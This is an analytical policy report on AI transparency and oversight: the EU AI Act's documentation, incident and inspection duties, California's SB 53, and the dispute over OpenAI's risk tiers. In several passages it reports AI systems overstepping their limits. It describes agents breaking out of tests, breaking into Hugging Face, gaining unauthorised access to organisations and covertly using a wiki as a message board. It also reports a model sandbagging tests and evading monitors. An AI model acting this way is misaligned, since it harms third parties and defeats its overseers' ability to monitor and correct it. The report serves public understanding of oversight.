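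Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking tools, and few civilian agencies could replace it soon. But it also breaks into foreign systems, so it may value a model for the hacking abilities that worry others.

Smaller companies have a more commercial complaint. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, writes that the administration generally left smaller companies and open-source developers out of its conversations, though Forlini's sources said some smaller companies attended the August meeting. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, discusses the argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers because they know what reviewers expect and can plan their launches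 around it, while a company approaching the threshold for the first time has to guess.

The framework could help or hurt open-weight developers. They avoid a delay of up to 30 days, which helps them catch up. But Nolan reports an argument that customers may come to prefer closed models with apparent government approval, and companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model. These are predictions so far, and nobody has shown that a company lost business because of the framework. Publishing the definitions would tell companies whether they are eligible, with almost no harm to security.

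Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose testers had just lost and regained access to new American models.

### When telling the government first is easier to defend

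A developer has better reason to tell the government before the public about some of its model's discoveries. One example would be a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets.

A software company can often fix a flaw in its own program within days, but a weakness in a widely used encryption method can affect thousands of products, and replacing the method may take years. Attackers can also copy encrypted data now and read it once a technique for breaking the encryption becomes available. Publishing the details of a weakness immediately would therefore help attackers long before most organisations could protect themselves. Many of the people who want the testing framework published could accept a delay in publishing such details.

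They might still ask which part of the government should know. The NSA reads foreign secrets as well as protecting American ones, so it could have an interest in leaving a weakness unfixed. Agencies that set encryption standards or defend civilian networks have a clearer interest in fixing it, so there is good reason to tell them at the same time.

Secrecy also becomes less useful as other researchers catch up. If a rival state finds the same weakness, secrecy hides it only from the people still relying on the old method.

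If the company announced only that it had found a weakness and considered the immediate risk low, the public would have to trust that judgement. Independent cryptographers could examine the work in confidence, as evaluators already do with unreleased models, and say whether they agree. A publication date, which the company could extend if repairs took longer than expected, would also keep a temporary restriction from becoming permanent.

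Neither the June order nor the October demand clearly requires a developer to report a weakness found during ordinary research. The order's testing section concerns access to models, and the demand concerns incidents involving them. Under these two documents, the company could therefore decide for itself whom to tell.

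## The EU's duties to document models, inform users and open them to inspection

The European Union's AI Act is a public law backed by fines, unlike the American testing framework. It became law in 2024 and applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer AI models or systems in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

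The Act uses "provider" for both a company that develops a general-purpose model and a company that puts an AI system on the market or into use under its own name, such as a software firm that builds a loan-scoring program on someone else's model.

Lawmakers changed several dates in summer 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the new dates for high-risk systems and for marking AI-generated content.

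| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and the duty to tell people about chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of systems that were already on the market in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Developers' duties for models released before August 2025 |
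| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The delays affect high-risk systems. They do not change the AI Office's powers over developers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the amendments were still being negotiated.

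### What every developer owes

The European Commission's text of *Article 53*, which includes the 2026 amendments, gives three groups different information about a general-purpose model:

- **Regulators** can ask for technical documentation covering how the developer trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. An annex adds the number of parameters, the computing power used in training and the known or estimated energy consumption.
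- **Companies that build AI systems on the model** must get enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. Their annex covers the model's design and the type and origin of its data, but leaves out computing power and energy.
- **The public** gets a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

The developer must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect website owners' decisions to opt out of data collection.

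The AI Office can therefore obtain facts that most companies refuse to publish, such as the computing power used in training. But regulators get the documentation only if they ask, so a developer could leave it incomplete for years without anyone outside the company noticing.

The public summary follows a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. According to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the summary lists the main data collections and explains the other sources. For data collected from the web, the template asks large developers to list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. This is much more specific than the summaries companies have posted in California. If the site that hosts an illustrator's portfolio ranked in the top 10%, she could learn that a developer had collected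 material from it, but not whether the developer had taken her drawings.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and design do not have to provide the first two sets of documents. They must still provide the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

### The extra duties for the most powerful models

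The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. At roughly six calculations per parameter per token, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

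Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the article that sets out the extra duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from its development. It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. It must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

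The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks out of a test and is caught before it damages anything may fall outside the definition, even though regulators would learn a lot from it.

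### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses to sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to the articles reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

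The transparency chapter puts Article 53's documentation requirements into a form. Labels on the form show whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Signatories promise to answer those companies' requests for further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years.

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory must write a safety framework, much as companies promised in Seoul, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. For each model, it must also write a *model report* explaining which risks it tested for, what it found, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes any outside evaluations.

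A company should give the AI Office its model report by the time the model reaches the market. It can take up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report first. Google's first public card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the Code existed, would have been a day late even with that extension. A company must also update its report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable.

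These reports go to the AI Office. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluations of models with systemic risk. But a company can skip them if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become common because few organisations can do this work.

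After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbour researchers asked for in 2024, but each company still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators.

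For incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

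The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Who signed

By early August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Google signed but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

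xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright chapter an overreach. Meta refused to sign anything. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

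Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis. Article 55 requires testing but does not itself require outside evaluators, model reports every six months or a promise not to retaliate against researchers. His complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because a company that doesn't sign faces more uncertainty about what the Commission will accept. The Act's duties also apply whether or not a company signs. xAI still needs a copyright policy and technical documentation, and Meta still has to report serious incidents if its model has systemic risk.

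The European Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) that "most of the relevant providers" had signed the code, but did not name them. That August, it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that more than 180 signatories had joined a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

### How the AI Office can demand documents or a model

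The AI Office prefers to start by talking. It calls its technical discussions with developers a "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers when they are not enough. Those powers allow it to go further in several steps:

1. **A structured dialogue.** The AI Office may ask informally about tests and safeguards. It can skip this step.
2. **A request for information.** Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documents a developer must keep and anything else necessary to judge whether it complies. The request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.
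3. **An evaluation of the model.** Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it.
4. **Orders.** Under Article 93 the Commission can tell a developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also accept a developer's own commitments and make them binding.

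The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains what "access" can mean. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights and the servers that host it, and for permission to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the testers' work.

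On paper, this is far more than any outside evaluator of a closed model is known to have received. The Commission also chooses the experts. It must consider any contract they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months, which could count against the most experienced evaluators. The developer can object in writing to an expert's appointment but has no veto.

Articles 91 and 92, however, give the Commission powers to investigate. They don't require a developer to submit every new model for testing before release, which the British and American governments have asked companies to do. Neither article requires the Commission to publish what it finds.

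Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores an order, refuses access to a model, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million for refusing access, so it would gain little by refusing in order to avoid a fine for something else. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

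Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which he thought understated their significance. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports more than 30 recipients. Some requests dealt with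 safety and security, others with copyright and transparency.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This is efficient, but companies with good informal contacts may have faced fewer formal written questions, to which a false answer can lead to a fine.

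The first test of the reporting duty came in September. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before the public did. The Code gave OpenAI five days to report the episode if it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. Without the filing date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was late.

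Some European politicians thought the Commission was relying too much on companies to come forward. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. He also called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first requests concerned outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including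 whether models ran in environments they could not escape from.

A spokesperson later said the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

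OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission's requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was assessing the replies and that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. That timing comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Commission confirmed only the requests and the replies.

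No company is publicly known to have refused a formal request or missed its deadline, but the evidence is limited because the Commission names few recipients and publishes neither the deadlines nor the answers. The Commission has also not announced any demand for access to a model under Article 92. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, but Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos before the enforcement powers began, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported. ENISA's tests therefore show that these companies cooperate with a European agency, but are weak evidence of how they would respond to an order.

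### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal argument if the Commission opens proceedings, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers told reporters in October that the Act might not cover them for that reason.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg described another theory, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support because it includes risks from the "development" of a model. If that word has any effect, a developer must consider some dangers that arise before release. The exclusion for research also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission might argue that a test connected to the open internet had become real-world testing. The companies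 could answer that they never intended to test their models on outsiders.

If the model that escaped was already on the EU market, an exclusion for work before release fits poorly. If it was an unreleased prototype, the Commission would have to rely more heavily on the word "development", or show that the same poor risk assessment affected a model the company had released. A narrow reading would leave a large gap in the coverage of models that companies use only internally.

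### What deployers receive and what they must tell people

The Act's heaviest duties for deployers concern high-risk systems, such as those used to assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or mark exams. The provider of such a system must supply instructions explaining its purpose, accuracy, known limits and foreseeable risks, and how people should oversee it. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow those instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents.

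An employer that plans to use a high-risk system on its workers must also tell them and their representatives beforehand. A deployer that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These rights depend on the high-risk rules, so most people will have to wait until December 2027 for them.

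Article 50 protects a wider audience and already applies. Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features. For example, a shop whose cameras analyse customers' expressions to choose advertisements must put up a visible notice. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. A newspaper does not have to label such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

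A company that provides a chatbot must design it to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, sound and video. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, but deployers got no extra time for their own notices.

National authorities will enforce most of these rules. Only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025. People in countries without a working authority may have rights that nobody enforces.

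### One model on its way to a bank

Suppose a developer trains a model with systemic risk. A software firm builds a loan-scoring program on it and sells the program to a bank, which uses it to help decide who gets a mortgage.

| Who owes it | To whom | What | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | AI Office | Documentation on request, and reports of serious incidents | August 2025 |
| Developer | Software firm | The model's abilities, limits and technical requirements | August 2025 |
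| Developer | Public | Summary of the training data | August 2025 |
| Software firm | Bank | Instructions, accuracy figures, known risks and how to oversee the program | December 2027 |
| Software firm | Authorities | Technical documentation on request, and reports of serious incidents | December 2027 |
| Bank | Software firm and authorities | Reports of serious incidents | December 2027 |
| Bank | Market surveillance authority | Results of its fundamental rights assessment | December 2027 |
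| Bank | Loan applicant | Notice that it uses the program, and an explanation on request | December 2027 |

A fundamental rights assessment sets out who an AI system could harm, how, and what the organisation using the system (the deployer) will do about it. Public bodies must carry one out for most high-risk systems, and banks must do so for credit scoring. The Commission published a draft template in November 2026, and Uuk notes that deployers will have to use the final version.

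Each company in the chain passes on less than it received. The developer's model report may describe a weakness in how the model reasons about income, but the software firm has no right to that report. The firm gets the documentation for companies building on the model, tests its own program and gives the bank the test results. The applicant learns that the bank used AI and can ask about the AI's role, but the bank does not have to name the model. If the developer leaves out an important limitation, the software firm and the bank may both comply with the law and still miss it.

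The bank's duties change if it does more of the work itself. If it builds a customer chatbot on the developer's model and runs it under its own name, it becomes the chatbot's provider and must give customers notice, a duty in force since August 2026. If its staff start scoring loans with a general-purpose assistant, they have changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one, and the bank may acquire all the duties that would otherwise fall on the software firm. The bank doesn't have to give its loan officers the notice for workers merely because they use the program, but it would if it used a high-risk system to judge their performance.

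### Objections about burden and confidentiality

Companies object that the paperwork takes time away from building products. The objection is strongest for small developers. Article 101 doesn't set a lower maximum fine for them, so a developer with €10 million in sales could in theory be fined €15 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. The extra duties seldom apply to small developers, because few can afford to train a model above the threshold. Many that publish their models openly need only a copyright policy and a data summary.

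The burden is easier to defend for large developers, because they already measure computing power, run safety tests and write system cards, and the Code gives them one form for much of the rest. California's SB 53 requires some of the same material, so a company can reuse part of its work. Meta and Google have a stronger case against requirements that change often or differ between countries, since each difference means writing another version of the same report.

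The concern about confidentiality is more serious. A developer's weights are among the most valuable things it owns, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Under Article 92 the Commission could ask for access to the weights on behalf of several outside experts at once. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and the experts must have security measures and keep what they learn confidential.

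The power to have logs switched off is the hardest part to accept, because companies use logs to notice when someone is copying their weights. There is a sound reason for the power, since logs could reveal the testers' questions to the developer. An independent party could keep sealed logs and show them to the developer only after a suspected theft, which would address most of both concerns. The rules neither require nor forbid this.

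Other critics think the law relies too heavily on what companies say about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to verify developers' claims, including their figures for computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and market bans where necessary.

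The AI Office may not have enough people to do this. Before the enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, recommends at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare. The office can appoint outside experts and consult a scientific panel of 60, but its own staff must decide which documents to ask for and recognise when an answer is incomplete.

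## California's SB 53 and the dispute over OpenAI's risk ratings

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves much more to the companies than the EU's AI Act does. A large developer writes its own safety framework, and the law requires it to follow what it wrote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. By 10 February, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

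### What the law requires

The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would just qualify, at 1.2 × 10²⁶. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a *frontier developer*. It is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

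| Subject | All frontier developers | Extra duties for large ones |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one |
| Transparency report, at or before release | Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
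| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | The same for statements about following the framework |
| Internal use of models | None | Regular summaries of risk assessments for the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who work on the most serious risks | An anonymous internal reporting channel |

All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

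Most of these duties concern *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. SB 53 does not require companies to disclose bias, bad medical advice or energy use.

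Unlike the Seoul commitments, the statute defines "deploy". A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Opening an experimental model to everyone with a free app, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be hard to describe as anything but deployment. A company could still argue that a small preview for selected partners is exempt.

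Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million per violation. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that publishes no transparency report faces no fine under the act. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU could fine the same company €15 million. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a report that omits three assessments could be one violation or three.

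The same amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The final text covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late changes to the bill narrowed the group who qualify. Covered employees can report a substantial danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but the act does not protect them if they go to the press. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An engineer outside the safety teams would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

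### Rules that companies write for themselves

A framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The state sets no thresholds of its own and does not approve the document. The company must review it every year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, the 30-day deadline allows a company to relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and tell the public a few weeks later.

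The case for this design is that the companies know the most about their models, and that the technology changes too fast for detailed legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma. Rules that come too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for later laws by trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices, with government bodies to verify what they claim. (One of the report's writers now works for Anthropic, one of its advisers for OpenAI, and another writer for the Office of Emergency Services.)

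So far, California relies much more on trusting AI companies than on verifying what they disclose. SB 53 gives no agency a right to test a model and requires no outside audit. The attorney general can investigate, but needs some reason to suspect a breach. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that the state will have to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Meanwhile, a small nonprofit has done the most visible checking by reading what OpenAI publishes.

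### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, which had graded companies' frameworks after the Seoul deadline, made its first allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models to be rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

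OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The company argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It had explained this in the model's system card. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, but OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

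Several people who read the framework rejected OpenAI's interpretation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. It also notes that OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

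Ambiguity is only a partial defence under SB 53. The statute excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. If a court decided that the safeguards were compulsory, OpenAI could have broken the law even if it honestly misread its own framework. OpenAI also wrote the rule and could have clarified it before the release, instead of in the card for the first model that triggered it.

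The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It also serves as the public summary that OpenAI must publish under the EU's code of practice. The company kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, which it says sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

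The new framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for most of these categories.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since broken SB 53 at least three times. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not mention the tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document sets out how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

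That reply does not address the main problem. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the framework it has published under the act, and OpenAI chose the new Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose. A rating under the Preparedness Framework helps OpenAI only if it also meets the new framework's requirements.

However, OpenAI promised less than the news coverage suggests. Nolan and Forlini write that OpenAI promised to give each new model a tier in all four categories. In the framework, OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach there "exploratory" and expects to rely more on monitoring after release. OpenAI says it will "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", but it doesn't promise to publish a tier.

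Two other passages support the Midas Project's position. OpenAI says, without the earlier qualification, that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It also says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. Because SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarise assessments under the framework and their results, OpenAI has to report results for those three categories in some form, whether or not it promised to publish tiers.

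The table compares the two frameworks with what OpenAI published about Astra. The middle column uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks three kinds of capability.

| Category | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework | Published about Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three tiers | Covered | A "Critical" rating |
| CBRN weapons | Three tiers | Covers biological and chemical weapons | Results of biology tests |
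| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | Not covered | No tier exists to report |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | Covers only AI that improves itself | Results of tests on alignment and evading monitors |

For cyber offence, the omission withholds little information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says that a "Critical" model can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The description of Tier 3 is nearly the same. A reader with both documents can work out that Astra belongs in Tier 3, and OpenAI gave the public the more alarming label.

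The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating for loss of control. A Tier 2 model in this category can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert, and can "reliably" evade a variety of detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being noticed, and could "sometimes" evade internal monitors when told to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

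A reader can't tell from this whether Astra is in Tier 1 or Tier 2. Someone has to judge whether evading some monitors some of the time counts as doing so reliably, and OpenAI's staff know far more than outsiders about how hard the tests were. This is the most serious gap the Midas Project found, though the Astra card contains a good deal of relevant evidence.

### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be dated internal records of what OpenAI's safety staff decided before each release. If they assigned a tier for loss of control but the company did not publish it, OpenAI would have followed its framework, and a court would have to decide whether the test results in the card were an adequate summary. The statute does not require a transparency report to state a tier or rating, which helps OpenAI on that point. If staff assessed the risk without using the tiers, the case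 would depend on whether using them was "appropriate and practicable". If they did not assess the risk at all, it would be very difficult to argue that OpenAI had followed the framework.

The European Commission's AI Office may already have much of this evidence. As a signatory of the EU's code, OpenAI must give the office a model report on each of its most powerful models. OpenAI says in its framework that this report documents the results of its risk assessments, and equates it with the transparency report under SB 53. If the European version contains tiers, OpenAI has left them out of what it published in California. It could have done so for security reasons, but SB 53 would then have required it to describe and justify the omission.

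California's attorney general could subpoena the same records, and the law would protect a member of the safety staff who disclosed them to him. OpenAI could also publish a tier and a short explanation for each of the three categories, which would reveal little that an attacker could use.

No official finding on either of the Midas Project's allegations is publicly known. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, but the caption of the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies when testing experimental models, so a judgment against the company might not resolve the question of the tiers.

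### The reward for vague promises

OpenAI gave the Midas Project something to check by describing three tiers for loss of control, with examples. If it had promised only to consider such risks as appropriate, the group would have had much less to complain about. This gives other companies a reason to make their frameworks vaguer when they next revise them.

Most frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect, and the law gives companies a new reason to keep them that way. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks available in late 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers found many elements missing or poorly specified, though they accept that a young field will do badly against industries with decades of practice.

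This incentive has limits. A framework that fails to address the ten topics is a violation, and a fine of $1 million is too small to determine how a company worth billions writes its safety policy. Bad publicity and the risk of a larger lawsuit probably matter more. OpenAI's framework must also satisfy the EU's code, which requires the company to justify the remaining risk, and that is hard to do without some standard of what is acceptable.

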